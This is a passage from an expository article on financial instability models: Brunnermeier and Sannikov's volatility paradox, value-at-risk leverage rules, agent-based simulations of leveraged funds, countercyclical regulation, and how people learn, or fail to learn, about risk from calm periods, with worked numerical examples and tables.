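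Brunnermeier and Sannikov trace the small effects in the earlier models to the assumption that recovery is certain. Suppose a household requires a return of 5%, and an asset will produce output worth 3 over the next year. If the household knows it can then resell the asset for 100, it will pay 103/1.05, or about 98. It will therefore buy once the price has fallen by only 2%, which limits how far the loop can push the price down. Suppose instead that the resale price is equally likely to be 100 or 70. The household will then pay only (3 + 85)/1.05, or about 84.

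In this model, recovery is never certain. Another bad shock may follow the first, so buyers have to allow for the price sinking towards the households' valuation, and that fear lowers the price immediately. It also explains why one can't work out what happens at low risk by assuming no shocks and then adding very small ones. Without shocks, experts in the basic model would hold no equity. With exogenous risk of only 0.01%, they hold equity worth 9.28% of total wealth, to protect themselves against one another's sales rather than against the shocks.

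This answers the objection that the loop must be weak in principle, but it doesn't show how strong the loop is in an actual economy. Brunnermeier and Sannikov chose a simple model to make the mechanism clear, and left it to others to fit a detailed model to data. Kocherlakota's point that the loop's strength depends on the parameter values applies to their model too, since changing the households' productivity changes the result.

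### How sharing risk can add to it

Brunnermeier and Sannikov find that the system as a whole can become less stable when banks sell loans to one another and insure one another against defaults, even though doing so should make each bank safer.

To show this, they add a risk to the model that an expert will occasionally lose a large part of its capital while the others lose nothing. If the loss exceeds its equity, the expert defaults, and its lenders have to spend money checking that the capital was really destroyed and not stolen. Lenders recover this expense by adding a surcharge to the interest on loans, which is higher for experts with higher leverage. In the numerical example, the surcharge is 1 percentage point for each unit of leverage above 1, so an expert with a leverage of 2 pays 1 percentage point more interest on everything it borrows.

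More expensive credit makes crises milder, even though it is hardest to bear in a slump, because experts respond by borrowing less in the first place. With exogenous risk of 10%, their steady-state leverage is 1.4 instead of 2.1. Endogenous risk drops significantly, but capital is worth less and investment is lower.

If the experts insure one another against individual bad luck, for example by pooling their loans or trading credit default swaps (which pay out if a borrower defaults), each expert's individual risk disappears, and so does the surcharge. Without the surcharge, the experts take on as much leverage as in the basic version of the model, so shocks that hit all of them at once cause larger fire sales.

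The effect occurs even when everyone understands the insurance. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny reached a similar conclusion about financial innovation at about the same time, but their model assumes that people overlook certain bad outcomes. The effect does require the common risk to stay with the experts, who as a group still hold all of it however they trade it among themselves. If they could pass it to households, nothing would start the loop, and Brunnermeier and Sannikov cite work by Di Tella showing that the instability would then vanish. Sharing risk only within the financial sector can therefore destabilise the system, while sharing it more widely may stabilise it. Brunnermeier and Sannikov add that the innovations always improve welfare if regulation also makes experts keep adequate equity.

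### Calm economies and calm years

In each column of the table, exogenous risk never changes. The model therefore does not follow one economy through a quiet decade, which is what people usually mean when they invoke the volatility paradox. It also does not predict what happens when an economy's shocks become smaller, or how long its banks take to adjust.

Within a single economy, the model behaves unlike Minsky's account of a boom, in which confidence raises leverage. Leverage in the model is lowest at the steady state, when everything is going well, and rises as the experts lose wealth. Experts who hold all the capital with 47% of the wealth have a leverage of 2.1. If losses cut their share of the wealth to 40% and they still hold all the capital, their leverage rises to 2.5. To model leverage that rises in good times, economists have used value-at-risk limits on borrowing.

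The length of a calm spell makes no difference either. The future depends only on the experts' current share of wealth, so an economy that has been at the steady state for twenty years is in no more danger than one that arrived there yesterday. A crisis is furthest away at the steady state. The experts' share has to fall before a crisis can occur, and volatility begins to rise as soon as the share falls, so recent volatility would give an observer some warning. The model therefore does not support the claim that calm tends to precede crises, although the economy it describes is usually calm.

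The effect of exogenous risk on leverage also depends on the lenders' surcharge. The next table shows the experts' steady-state share of wealth with and without it, and the leverage each share implies.

| Exogenous risk | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wealth, no surcharge | 0.4678 | 0.3291 | 0.1569 | 0.0994 | 0.0928 |
| Leverage, no surcharge | 2.1 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 10.8 |
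| Share of wealth, with surcharge | 0.7135 | 0.7086 | 0.7072 | 0.7071 | 0.7071 |
| Leverage, with surcharge | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Without the surcharge, leverage roughly quintuples as exogenous risk falls from 10% to 0.1%. This is a much smaller increase than Bookstaber's investors would choose, since they double their leverage whenever volatility halves. In the model, leverage rises only from 2.1 to 3.0 when exogenous risk drops from 10% to 5%.

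With the surcharge, removing common shocks hardly changes leverage, because the cost of credit already limits borrowing to a level at which those shocks scarcely matter. In an economy without common shocks, experts borrow until the square of their leverage, minus one, equals their impatience divided by the surcharge rate. Their impatience is the difference between their 6% discount rate and the 5% interest rate, or 1 percentage point. The surcharge rate is also 1%, so leverage is the square root of 2, or about 1.41.

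Under this surcharge, a bank with a leverage of 10 would pay an extra 9 percentage points on its debt, which few banks could survive. A gentler surcharge would leave more room for exogenous risk to affect leverage. But the comparison shows that low risk leads to heavy borrowing only where risk is what limits borrowing. Where lenders' charges or regulations limit borrowing first, a decline in risk may have very little effect on it. Brunnermeier and Sannikov's figures for time spent in crisis at different levels of risk cover only the version without the surcharge, so they don't show whether crises persist as much at low risk when credit is expensive.

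### When fundamental risk varies over time

Mendo partly closes the gap between calm economies and calm years within one economy, because in his model the volatility of outside shocks drifts up and down around an average. Banks and other experts know this and adjust as it changes. He also adds panics, in which everyone suddenly fears that the experts cannot repay their debts.

If households had to take over all the capital, its price would fall. A panic can come true only if the experts' losses from that fall would exceed their equity. Mendo chose the model's parameters so that asset prices fall by at most 30% in such a collapse, which happens about once in 35 years. A 30% fall wipes out the equity of anyone whose leverage exceeds 3.3.

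The danger to the economy depends on how much wealth the experts have. When they are rich, they can hold all the capital with little debt, and neither panics nor ordinary shocks do much harm. When they are poor, they have already sold capital to households, and shocks move prices as Brunnermeier and Sannikov describe. Mendo calls the range in between risky low-volatility periods. Experts here hold all the capital and can absorb ordinary shocks by borrowing more, so output and prices are as steady as in the safe state. But the experts have borrowed heavily and prices are high, so a panic would ruin them. This danger would show in their balance sheets but not in the recent behaviour of output.

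When outside shocks become smaller, experts borrow more to buy capital, and its price rises. Both changes increase the damage that a panic would do. Mendo finds that total instability is U-shaped in the size of the shocks. Reducing large shocks makes the economy more stable, but past a certain point, reducing them further makes it less stable because the added damage from panics outweighs the benefit of smaller shocks.

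This result depends on the panics. Without them, smaller shocks reduce ordinary fluctuations or leave them unchanged, even though the loop amplifies each shock more. Mendo states that the volatility paradox does not by itself imply a less stable economy, which agrees with the fall in peak total volatility in the earlier model.

His result also rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the fear that starts a panic arrives at random, at a rate he chooses. The second is that any institution that stays safe while the others take risks faces a prohibitive penalty. He defends the second assumption by noting that fund managers who lag the market for long tend to lose their jobs, and cites the Tiger Management funds during the dot-com bubble. Wojnilower similarly advised his banking clients to stay with the majority. Without the penalty, some institutions might stay safe and wait for the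 crash, and the system as a whole could be less exposed.

Even in this model, a long calm does not increase the danger. During a risky low-volatility period, the experts slowly grow richer, and since they already hold all the capital, their leverage falls. If they go long enough without a panic, they reach the safe state. The danger comes from a drop in outside volatility, and only if it happens while the experts hold less than all the capital. If they already hold all of it, they have nothing more to buy when shocks get smaller. Mendo's proof again compares economies with different constant volatility, and he relies on numerical examples for the case in which volatility varies.

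*Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026) replaces the risk-tolerant households in its main model with financial firms that face a limit on leverage. The firms' balance sheets are more volatile than the households', and the economy spends more time close to a state in which those able to bear risk hold too little wealth. The central bank's policy problem is otherwise much the same, so the danger does not seem to depend on the leveraged owners being banks.

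*Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) presents a statistical model of many economic series in which bad shocks can raise later volatility and high volatility can depress later activity. It cites Brunnermeier and Sannikov as one explanation for these links. Firm-level evidence also fits parts of the theory. *Tackling the volatility paradox* measures how long one firm's losses go on raising risk in the rest of the financial system. The effect lasts for less time before crises, in stock market booms and when banks take more risk, and for longer during crises and fire sales. These papers provide evidence about changes over time in real economies, which a comparison between permanently calm and permanently risky economies cannot provide. But a common cause, such as cheap credit, could produce these changes.

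## Models in which borrowing limits follow recent volatility

Bookstaber's investors double their leverage when volatility halves. A bank that sets its borrowing by value-at-risk, as is common, does the same. In models built on this rule, unlike in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's, leverage is procyclical, meaning it rises in good times and falls in bad times.

### The value-at-risk rule

Suppose a bank keeps just enough equity to cover the value-at-risk (VaR) of its whole portfolio. If the VaR is 10% of assets, equity must also be 10% of assets, so leverage is 10. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2011), in *Balance Sheet Capacity and Endogenous Risk*, write the rule as follows:

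equity = VaR per dollar of assets × assets

leverage = assets ÷ equity = 1 ÷ VaR per dollar of assets

The table applies the rule to a bank with equity of 10, first with a VaR of 10% and then, after markets have calmed, with a VaR of 5%. In each case, asset prices then fall by 3%.

| | VaR of 10% | VaR of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Assets / debt / equity at the start | 100 / 90 / 10 | 200 / 190 / 10 |
| Assets after the fall | 97 | 194 |
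| Equity after the fall | 7 | 4 |
| Sales if VaR does not change | 27 | 114 |
| Sales if VaR is 10% after the fall | 27 | 154 |

In the calmer market, the same fall forces the bank to sell more than five times as much if its VaR returns to 10%. With equity of 4 and a VaR of 10%, it can hold only 40 of assets, so it must sell 154 of its 194. The higher leverage accounts for 114 of these sales, and the rise in VaR for the other 40. The bank would have to sell even if it had lost nothing, because a rise in VaR from 5% to 10% halves the assets that equity of 10 can support.

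The rule also makes banks buy when prices rise. At a VaR of 10%, a 3% gain lifts equity to 13, and the bank buys another 27 in assets. Most households don't behave like this. A family with a house worth 100 and a mortgage of 80 has leverage of 5. If the house's value rises 10% and the family borrows no more, its leverage drops to 3.7. Large American investment banks, however, tended to raise their leverage as their assets grew.

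A bank that allows for more extreme losses borrows much less, but its leverage still depends on volatility. Aymanns and Farmer (2014), in *The dynamics of the leverage cycle*, calculate that a bank using a 99% VaR sets its leverage at about 0.42 divided by volatility if it assumes returns follow a normal distribution. If it assumes the fattest tails that a symmetric distribution with the same volatility can have, the 0.42 falls to 0.14. In both cases, leverage doubles when volatility halves.

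The rule is sensible for one bank acting alone. Volatility tends to persist, so a bank that cuts its leverage after a turbulent month is usually responding to a real danger. The rule causes problems when many banks follow it and their trades move the prices they all use to estimate risk.

### When banks forecast volatility correctly

In the model of Danielsson and colleagues, banks share a market with value investors, such as pension funds, who buy more of an asset when its price falls. Random changes in the value investors' demand are the only outside shocks. Banks don't mind risk and would buy any asset with a high enough expected return, but the VaR rule limits their purchases. They know exactly how volatile prices will be, including the effect of their own trading. The banks' total equity matters, but not how it is divided among them.

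Solving the model gives a formula for volatility at each level of bank equity. The next table applies it to the paper's numerical example, in which volatility would be 45% a year without any banks. Equity is in the model's own units.

| Bank equity | Close to 0 | 14 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of the risky asset | 45% | 67% | 35% | 9% |
| Risky assets per unit of bank equity | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4.3 |

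Banks with little equity make prices more volatile, because a price fall cuts their equity and forces them to sell. This effect is greatest when equity is about 14. Banks with almost no equity are too small to affect the price, while banks with plenty buy what others are selling and keep volatility well below 45%. The formula gives a peak volatility of about one and a half times the level without banks, whatever the parameters.

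The same banks can therefore make ordinary days quieter and extreme falls larger. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson and colleagues) simulates a year and a half of prices with and without banks, using the same outside shocks. The price rises slowly and then crashes even without the banks, but both the rise and the crash are much bigger with them. Unrelated assets held by the same banks also fall together, as in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model.

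Yet the high leverage in the calm state does not by itself put the banks in more danger. At an equity of 40, they hold 1.0 of risky assets per unit of equity, and asset volatility is 35%. At an equity of 80, they hold 4.3, and asset volatility is 9%. In both cases, the volatility of their equity is about 37% a year. The rule keeps this figure constant as long as the banks forecast volatility correctly. They reach the dangerous range only after heavy losses, and volatility rises as they approach it.

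Danielsson and colleagues also write that the longer volatility stays low, the more violent the eventual correction. Their model does not show this because, as in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's, the length of a calm spell has no effect. They acknowledge that history would matter in a more complex version, such as one where traders forecast volatility from recent returns.

Adrian and Boyarchenko (2012), in *Intermediary Leverage Cycles and Financial Stability*, put the VaR rule into a model of a whole economy. Households can own capital directly or lend to banks, which also finance new investment. Outside shocks change the productivity of capital and households' demand for cash. Banks can default or become so short of funds that they run down their investments. Adrian and Boyarchenko simulate the economy many times to estimate the probability of each outcome over the following years.

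When volatility is low, leverage is high and banks are more likely to run short of funds later. Raising volatility from a low level makes default less likely, as the volatility paradox suggests, but raising it beyond a certain level makes default more likely. Mendo found a similar U-shape when he varied the size of outside shocks.

This model is closer than Brunnermeier and Sannikov's to the claim that calm precedes crises, because volatility changes within one economy and the danger comes later. But leverage rises when volatility falls because the model assumes that banks follow a VaR rule. It shows what happens if they follow the rule, but it is not evidence that they do.

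### Funds that must sell when prices fall

Other economists have used agent-based models, in which simulated traders each follow a simple rule and a computer finds the price at which supply equals demand at every step. *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009) simulates ten investment funds that buy a single asset when its price is below its true value. When the asset is 10% too cheap, the least aggressive fund invests half its wealth. The most aggressive fund tries to invest five times its wealth at that price, borrowing the difference from a bank.

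The bank caps each fund's leverage. If a price fall pushes a fund over the cap, the bank makes a margin call, a demand for partial repayment that the fund can meet only by selling. The other participants are noise traders, whose demand varies at random but drifts back towards the asset's true value, and investors who move their money to funds that have done well. The basic version isolates the effect of leverage by using a cap that does not depend on volatility.

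With noise traders alone, price changes follow a nearly normal distribution. Adding funds that cannot borrow lowers volatility slightly and leaves the distribution much the same. When funds can borrow up to a leverage of 10, both small price changes and very large falls become more common. The chance of a fall larger than R is roughly proportional to R<sup>−2.5</sup>, so falls twice as large are still about one-sixth as common. With a normal distribution, the frequency drops much faster as the falls get larger.

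The funds steady the price by buying as it falls, until they reach the leverage cap and have to sell as it falls further. In the simulations, all the largest falls occur when at least one fund is at its maximum leverage. Crashes usually follow ordinary changes in the noise traders' demand, so a random change still has to start the fall, but it doesn't have to be as large as the crash.

Leverage in the simulated market rises between crashes even though no fund becomes more reckless. Aggressive funds earn more while the market is quiet, so investors give them more money and they make up more of the market. A crash then bankrupts them. In one run, two crashes wiped out all but the two least aggressive funds. In another set of simulations, nine funds had a maximum leverage of 3, and a tenth earned more than the others when its maximum was higher. This suggests that calm can increase risk-taking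 across a market without making any individual complacent. Minsky described similar pressure on banks that lagged behind their competitors.

Thurner and colleagues then make the cap depend on volatility over the previous ten steps. A cap that is normally 10 drops to 5 when recent volatility is 10% per step. Although the cap never exceeds its normal level, funds default more often than under a fixed cap when the normal cap is between 7 and 15. A rise in volatility lowers every fund's cap at once, so they all have to sell while the price is already falling. With a normal cap of 10, prices are also more volatile on average.

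The result depends on how the funds trade, and Thurner and colleagues accept that their demand function is fairly arbitrary. If a fund never sold as the price fell, and the bank kept the shares it took over when the fund failed, the loop would disappear. They report that something like this happened with two failed Bear Stearns hedge funds. The lender tried to sell the funds' assets but kept them because there were so few buyers.

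### Basel II and compulsory hedging

Basel II, a set of international rules on bank capital, encouraged banks to use internal risk models such as VaR. *Leverage-induced systemic risk under Basle II and other credit risk policies* (Poledna, Thurner and colleagues, 2013) extends the ten-fund model to compare Basel II with two alternatives. In this version, funds can bet on price falls as well as rises.

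The model's version of Basel II limits borrowing through the haircut, the discount a lender applies to the value of collateral. With a haircut of 10%, a fund can borrow 90 against an asset worth 100, so its maximum leverage is 10. Once recent volatility passes a benchmark of about 1.2% per step (a week of trading), the haircut grows with it. If the maximum leverage is normally 15, it falls to 7.5 when volatility is twice the benchmark.

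One alternative is a fixed cap on leverage, called the unregulated case. The other requires funds to buy options that guarantee repayment of their loans even if the asset's price collapses. These options cost more when volatility is high, so this policy also makes borrowing harder after the price falls.

Compared with the fixed cap, both Basel II and compulsory hedging reduce defaults when leverage is low but increase them when it is high. The hedging result is more surprising because the options protect every loan separately. As with the insurance between experts in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, protecting each participant does not necessarily protect the market. Here, defaults rise because both policies require more buying and selling at the same time.

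These simulations are better suited to testing how volatility-based limits affect a crash than how calm leads to one. In both papers, the volatility rule can only lower the borrowing limit below a fixed maximum, so a long quiet period cannot raise that maximum. The models produce market crashes and failed funds, but they cannot produce a banking crisis because the bank has unlimited money and keeps lending after its customers default.

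### Cycles driven by past prices

Aymanns and Farmer let target leverage rise without limit as recent volatility falls. They simulate one bank, three stocks and a noise trader who initially has as much to invest as the bank. The bank estimates volatility from past prices, weighting the latest price movement at 10% and its previous estimate at 90%. For comparison, they run the same model with a bank that never borrows or sells to adjust its leverage.

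Stock prices vary little when the bank is passive, but when it follows the VaR rule, they repeatedly climb gradually and then collapse. The dividends vary far less than the prices. The bank's estimate of risk is lowest just before a crash, when its leverage is highest.

The way the bank estimates risk helps explain this pattern. Suppose it estimates volatility at 1% and has a target leverage of 10, and prices then fall by 5%. It squares the old estimate and the price fall, averages them with weights of 90% and 10%, and takes the square root. This raises its volatility estimate to about 1.8% and lowers its target leverage to 5.4. If the bank started with equity of 10 and assets of 100, it now has equity of 5 and assets of 95. At the new target it can hold only 27 in assets, so it has to sell 68.

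The target cannot rise nearly as fast. Even if prices stop moving, the estimate falls by only about 5% per step, so leverage can grow by just over 5% at a time. A single bad step can therefore undo many quiet ones. This links the size of a crash to the length of the calm spell before it, and the link is missing when banks forecast volatility correctly.

Aymanns and Farmer trace the cycle to the bank's own adjustments. If traders correctly forecast volatility and their own effect on prices, they would settle at a steady level of leverage. The bank in their model overshoots because it relies on old data and doesn't know how far its trades will move the price. Depending on the parameters, the system can settle down, cycle, become chaotic or break down completely. A cycle can occur without a large outside shock.

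The next table lists the main things that each model holds fixed, and what starts a crash or bout of distress in it.

| Model | Held fixed | What starts the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Danielsson and colleagues | Interest rate; how value investors respond to prices | A run of bad shocks to value investors' demand |
| Adrian and Boyarchenko | Tightness of the VaR rule; all banks identical | Shocks to productivity or to households' need for cash |
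| Thurner and colleagues | True value of the asset; interest rate of zero; each fund's aggression | Ordinary changes in noise traders' demand |
| Poledna and colleagues | As above, but borrowing has a cost under Basel II and compulsory hedging | Ordinary changes in noise traders' demand |
| Aymanns and Farmer | Lenders always willing to lend; no new equity from shareholders | The bank's own adjustments |

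### Countercyclical limits

If the danger comes from borrowing limits that loosen in calm markets and tighten in turbulent ones, regulators could try countercyclical limits instead. These hold leverage down in good times and let it rise in bad times, so that banks don't all have to sell at once.

The earlier example shows that letting leverage rise to prevent sales is practical only if leverage was modest before the fall. After a 3% fall, a bank that started with a leverage of 10 has assets of 97 and equity of 7. It could avoid selling anything if the regulator let its leverage rise to 13.9, though a further fall of 7.2% would then ruin it. A bank that started with a leverage of 20 has assets of 194 and equity of 4 after the same fall. The regulator would have to allow a leverage of 48.5 to spare it from selling, and a further fall of 2.1% would ruin it.

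Aymanns and Farmer represent the choice of policy in their model with a single number. At one setting the bank follows the VaR rule, at another it keeps its leverage constant, and at a third its leverage rises in proportion to volatility. If the policy is countercyclical enough and the bank's overall level of risk is low, the cycle disappears and prices settle down. But the market is always unstable above some level of leverage, and a countercyclical policy raises that level without removing it.

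They also test a regulator who relaxes the VaR limit after prices fall and tightens it after they rise. This can make the cycles smaller, but its success depends heavily on how strongly the regulator reacts. A fixed limit on leverage also works if it is low enough. This fits the results of Thurner and colleagues, whose funds crash under a high fixed cap.

Even if a regulator relaxed its own limit, private limits could force the same sales. Danielsson and colleagues support countercyclical capital requirements, but point out that banks would still use VaR to decide how much each trader may risk. Lenders would still demand larger haircuts in a downturn, and clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers of derivatives, would still collect payments every day.

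Banks must also be free to use their extra equity in a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues borrow a story from the economist Charles Goodhart about a traveller who arrives at a station and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take him because local rules require a taxi to be at the stand at all times. Similarly, a bank can't use capital in a crisis if it must hold that capital at all times. They suggest a basic capital requirement plus a second one that grows as the bank's assets grow. The bank could draw on the capital held under the second requirement in a downturn. When they wrote, they knew of no formal analysis of this idea.

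In Adrian and Boyarchenko's model, a tighter VaR rule makes default less likely, but it also makes credit more expensive and banks more likely to run short of funds for investment. When they replace the VaR rule with constant leverage, both defaults and funding shortages disappear. Output then grows more slowly in normal times than under the VaR rule, but does better when banks would otherwise have been short of funds. The comparison probably makes constant leverage look better than it is, because the formal result for that case also leaves out the shocks to households' need for cash.

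Poledna and colleagues find that investors who care only about average returns do best with a low fixed cap on borrowing, while fund managers do best with a high one. Banks prefer compulsory hedging, and none of the three groups prefers Basel II. In a real market, fund managers might therefore oppose the low cap that suits their investors.

### What a simulation can establish

In these models, rules that are sensible for each individual bank or fund are enough to cause crashes much larger than the shocks that start them, even when nobody panics or follows a trend. Researchers can also run the same simulated market twice and change only the leverage rule, which they can't do with real markets.

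These models do not show that this mechanism caused any particular crisis. The size of the effect depends on how much other investors buy as prices fall, which the researchers choose. Aymanns and Farmer made their noise trader large enough to steady the market somewhat, but not large enough to dominate it. Thurner and colleagues found interesting behaviour only when the funds and the noise traders had demand of similar size. If outside buyers were much larger or quicker to respond, the same leverage would do less damage.

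Realistic results are only weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism. In American share prices, the chance of a large movement falls roughly with the cube of its size. Thurner and colleagues reproduce this pattern with a maximum leverage of about 7.5. This is close to the American limit for buying shares with borrowed money, but they say that similarity may be a coincidence. Earlier models produced similar patterns without leverage, from traders who buy whatever has recently gone up.

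Option prices give reason to doubt that traders simply expect calm to last. Since at least 1987, share-index options that pay out after a large fall have implied much higher volatility than those that pay out after a large rise. The model of Danielsson and colleagues, in which traders fully understand the danger, reproduces this difference. Option prices do not settle how banks set their leverage, because a bank may buy protection against a crash while its risk department still bases its limits on recent volatility.

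Thurner and colleagues make a testable prediction. If they are right, extreme price movements should be more common, and turbulent days should cluster together more, when leverage limits are high than when they are low. To test the role of volatility-based limits as well, researchers would need to know which firms sold when prices fell, and whether they sold because their limits had tightened or because they had lowered their estimates of what the assets were worth.

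## How people judge a danger that has not struck lately

A bank that follows a value-at-risk rule borrows more after a calm period because its borrowing limit depends on recent volatility. People who follow no such rule can also take more risk after a calm period because they reason, correctly up to a point, that the absence of disasters is evidence that disasters are unlikely.

### What a clean record is worth

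Suppose someone knows nothing about a risky activity and regards every possible chance of failure, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. Statisticians call this starting belief a uniform prior. If the true chance of failure is p, then n trials in a row go well with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A clean record therefore counts heavily against high values of p and hardly at all against very low ones. Averaging p over the revised beliefs gives Laplace's rule of succession:

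chance of failure on the next trial = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

The answer is 50% before any trials, 8.3% after ten clean ones and just under 1% after 100. These figures depend somewhat on the starting belief. Another common starting belief, which puts more weight on values near 0% and 100%, gives about 0.5% after 100 clean trials.

A 1% chance of failure on the next trial is less reassuring to someone who plans to run many more. By the same reasoning, the chance of completing another 100 trials without a failure is 101/201, or about half. A clean record, however long, has only about an even chance of lasting as long again.

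The rule also assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure. Suppose the chance instead starts at 0.02% and rises by 0.02 percentage points with each trial, reaching 2% on the hundredth. There is still a 36% chance that all 100 trials go well. If they do, the rule gives a 1% chance of failure on the next trial, half the true figure, and even odds of completing another 100 trials, when the true chance is about 5%.

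Even a correct estimate of the chance of failure can mislead if exposure grows. Suppose a lender has $10 million at stake after ten trials without a failure, and $100 million after 100. The estimated chance of failure has fallen from 8.3% to 0.98%, but the expected loss has risen from $0.83 million to $0.98 million, and the worst possible loss is ten times as large.

A bank that has gone twenty years without a banking crisis has at most twenty trials for estimating the chance of one, though it is easy to count every repaid loan as a trial. With twenty trials, the rule gives a 1/22, or 4.5%, chance of a crisis in the following year. *Dissecting Mechanisms of Financial Crises* (Krishnamurthy and Li, 2020) takes 4% a year as the historical frequency of crises, so twenty quiet years are no reason to think that a country is safer than usual.

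### Russell's chicken

Bertrand Russell gave the best-known illustration of this problem in 1912. A man feeds a chicken every day, then eventually wrings its neck. *Minsky Moments, Russell Chickens, and Gray Swans* (Vercelli, 2009) expands the story into a parable about economists. A flock of chickens runs happily to the farmer each morning. One eccentric chicken has noticed that older chickens sometimes disappear, and suspects that the farmer is fattening them all for slaughter. The others blame a fox and point out that the farmer has promised a stronger fence. The eccentric chicken escapes that night, and a lorry takes the rest to the slaughterhouse in the morning.

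The flock's rule was wrong on only one morning, but that morning mattered most. Vercelli criticises the economist Robert Lucas, who wanted economics to study regular, repeated fluctuations. Lucas admitted in 1981 that the Great Depression didn't fit, but suggested that its importance might be fading as more ordinary years accumulated. Vercelli replies that crises recur, so economists need a theory that covers both calm years and crises. He compares crises to grey swans rather than black ones. European swans start dark grey and turn white as adults, so someone who knows how swans grow up can expect both colours.

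The parable doesn't rule out learning from experience, since the eccentric chicken did that too. It looked at what had happened to older chickens, while the rest of the flock relied only on their own mornings of being fed. A banker can likewise study crises in other countries and earlier centuries. Laplace's rule leaves out the fact that the daily feeding helps make the chicken worth killing. In Minsky's account, lending in a boom similarly improves the repayment record while building up dangerous debts.

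One weakness of the parable as an argument is that its readers know the ending. On every earlier morning the flock was right and the eccentric chicken would have gone hungry, and the story gives no way to tell how many mornings remain. Similarly, a banker who stops lending ten years too early may lose their job long before they are proved right.

### Learning from good years

*Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis and the Leverage Cycle* (Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues, 2011) models this kind of inference in banking. Each year is either good or bad. The chance of a good year is fixed at one of two values, but nobody knows which. Banks and their lenders begin with the same beliefs and revise them correctly after each year.

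Suppose the chance of a bad year is 10% in a safe economy and 30% in a dangerous one, and that both kinds of economy seem equally likely at the start. The table shows what a careful observer would believe after a run of good years.

| Good years in a row | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the economy is the safe kind | 50% | 56% | 68% | 78% | 93% |
| Estimated chance of a bad year next | 20% | 18.8% | 16.4% | 14.4% | 11.5% |

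Suppose a bank can invest 100 in one of two projects. The safer one returns 110 in a good year and 95 in a bad year, and the riskier one returns 120 or 45. The riskier project has the higher expected return if the chance of a bad year is below one in six. A bank that looks only at expected returns switches to it after three good years bring the bank's estimate of that chance below one in six. It then loses 55 in a bad year instead of 5.

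The switch is a good decision unless the economy is the dangerous kind. In that case the switch is a mistake, and there is a 34% chance that the first three years will all be good and lead the bank to make it. The bank can make this mistake without any error in reasoning, because it has seen too few years.

In the model, a bank that dislikes risk waits longer before switching to a riskier project. Competition shortens the wait, because a bank that also cares about beating its rivals' returns puts more weight on the average return and less on the risk. Growing optimism pushes rival banks into the same project, although Bhattacharya and colleagues had expected them to choose different ones.

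In the full version of the model, lenders know exactly what each bank holds, yet they charge less after good news as the banks' investments become riskier. Suppose a bank would repay everything it owes in a good year and half of it in a bad year. If lenders put the chance of a bad year at 20%, they need interest of 11.1% to break even. After ten good years, they put the chance at 11.5%. Even if the bank has moved into riskier projects and would now repay only 40% in a bad year, they need 7.4%. The bank can therefore borrow at a lower rate although lenders would lose more if it defaulted, so the interest rate does not restrain it from taking more risk.

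In the model of Bhattacharya and colleagues, regulation that limits how much banks borrow does not reduce defaults, because banks make up for the lost leverage by moving from the safer project to the riskier one. Limiting the excess of riskier over safer investments, relative to total borrowing, works better. The simulated funds of Thurner and colleagues became safer under a low fixed cap on leverage, but they had only one asset to buy and so could not switch to a riskier one.

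In the published version of *A reconsideration of Minsky's financial instability hypothesis*, Bhattacharya, Goodhart and colleagues (2015) attribute risk-taking after calm periods partly to people rationally updating their beliefs. Their model supports the claim that calm causes risk-taking. In the model, good years make a bad year more damaging but no more likely, and only while people are still learning, because their beliefs eventually settle on the truth.

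### Neglected risks

Other economists doubt that investors learn so carefully. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2011), in *Neglected risks, financial innovation, and financial fragility*, model investors who leave unlikely events out of their calculations. Sethi (2010), in *Rationality and Fragility in Financial Markets*, explains that banks in this model create too many securities that investors regard as close substitutes for traditional safe assets, but that turn out to be much riskier. If somebody reminds these investors of the danger, they may sell all their risky assets, whereas careful learners would sell only a few because they had already allowed for it.

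A later model in *Neglected Risks* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) derives the neglect from a mental shortcut that psychologists call representativeness. People exaggerate how common a trait is in a group if it is more common there than elsewhere. The standard example is red hair, which is more common in Ireland than in most countries, though most Irish people don't have it (*If You Think Irishmen Are Red Haired*, an account from Bocconi, Gennaioli's university). Similarly, a run of good news is typical of a healthy economy, so it makes investors too sure that the economy is healthy. A few pieces of bad news don't change their minds, because the healthy economy still seems the best match. After enough bad news, they switch abruptly to the opposite view.

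Economists have turned the shortcut into a formula, called diagnostic expectations, in which investors underestimate danger in calm periods and overestimate it in crises. For example, the correct probability of a dangerous state might now be 20%, when a year ago investors would have expected it to be 30% by now. The formula multiplies 20% by a power of the ratio 20/30, does the same for the safe state with the ratio 80/70, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With the power that Krishnamurthy and Li use, 0.9, the investors believe the probability is 13%. If a shock then raises the correct probability from 20% to 60%, they believe it is 88%.

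The power of 0.9 comes from surveys of economic and financial forecasts, which mostly concern ordinary ups and downs. Another estimate from the same line of research is 0.5. Neither is much evidence of how people judge an event that happens once in a generation.

### Whether beliefs have to shift

These models show that changing beliefs could lead to heavier borrowing in calm times. Krishnamurthy and Li ask whether a model of crises has to include changing beliefs. They start from a model like Brunnermeier and Sannikov's and add an occasional panic, in which all lenders withdraw their money at once and each bank loses 5% on whatever it has to sell to repay them. A panic does little harm if banks have borrowed little, but it sets off a fire sale and a crisis if they have borrowed heavily.

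Krishnamurthy and Li use a model in which the economy is either in a safe state, where panics almost never happen, or in a dangerous state, where they are frequent. Nobody can see which state the economy is in. When they fit the model to data, the dangerous state has about 0.56 panics a year, begins after nine safe years on average, and lasts about two years. The next table applies their formula for rational learning to these values, starting just after a panic.

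| Years since the last panic | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panics expected per year | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.064 | 0.058 |

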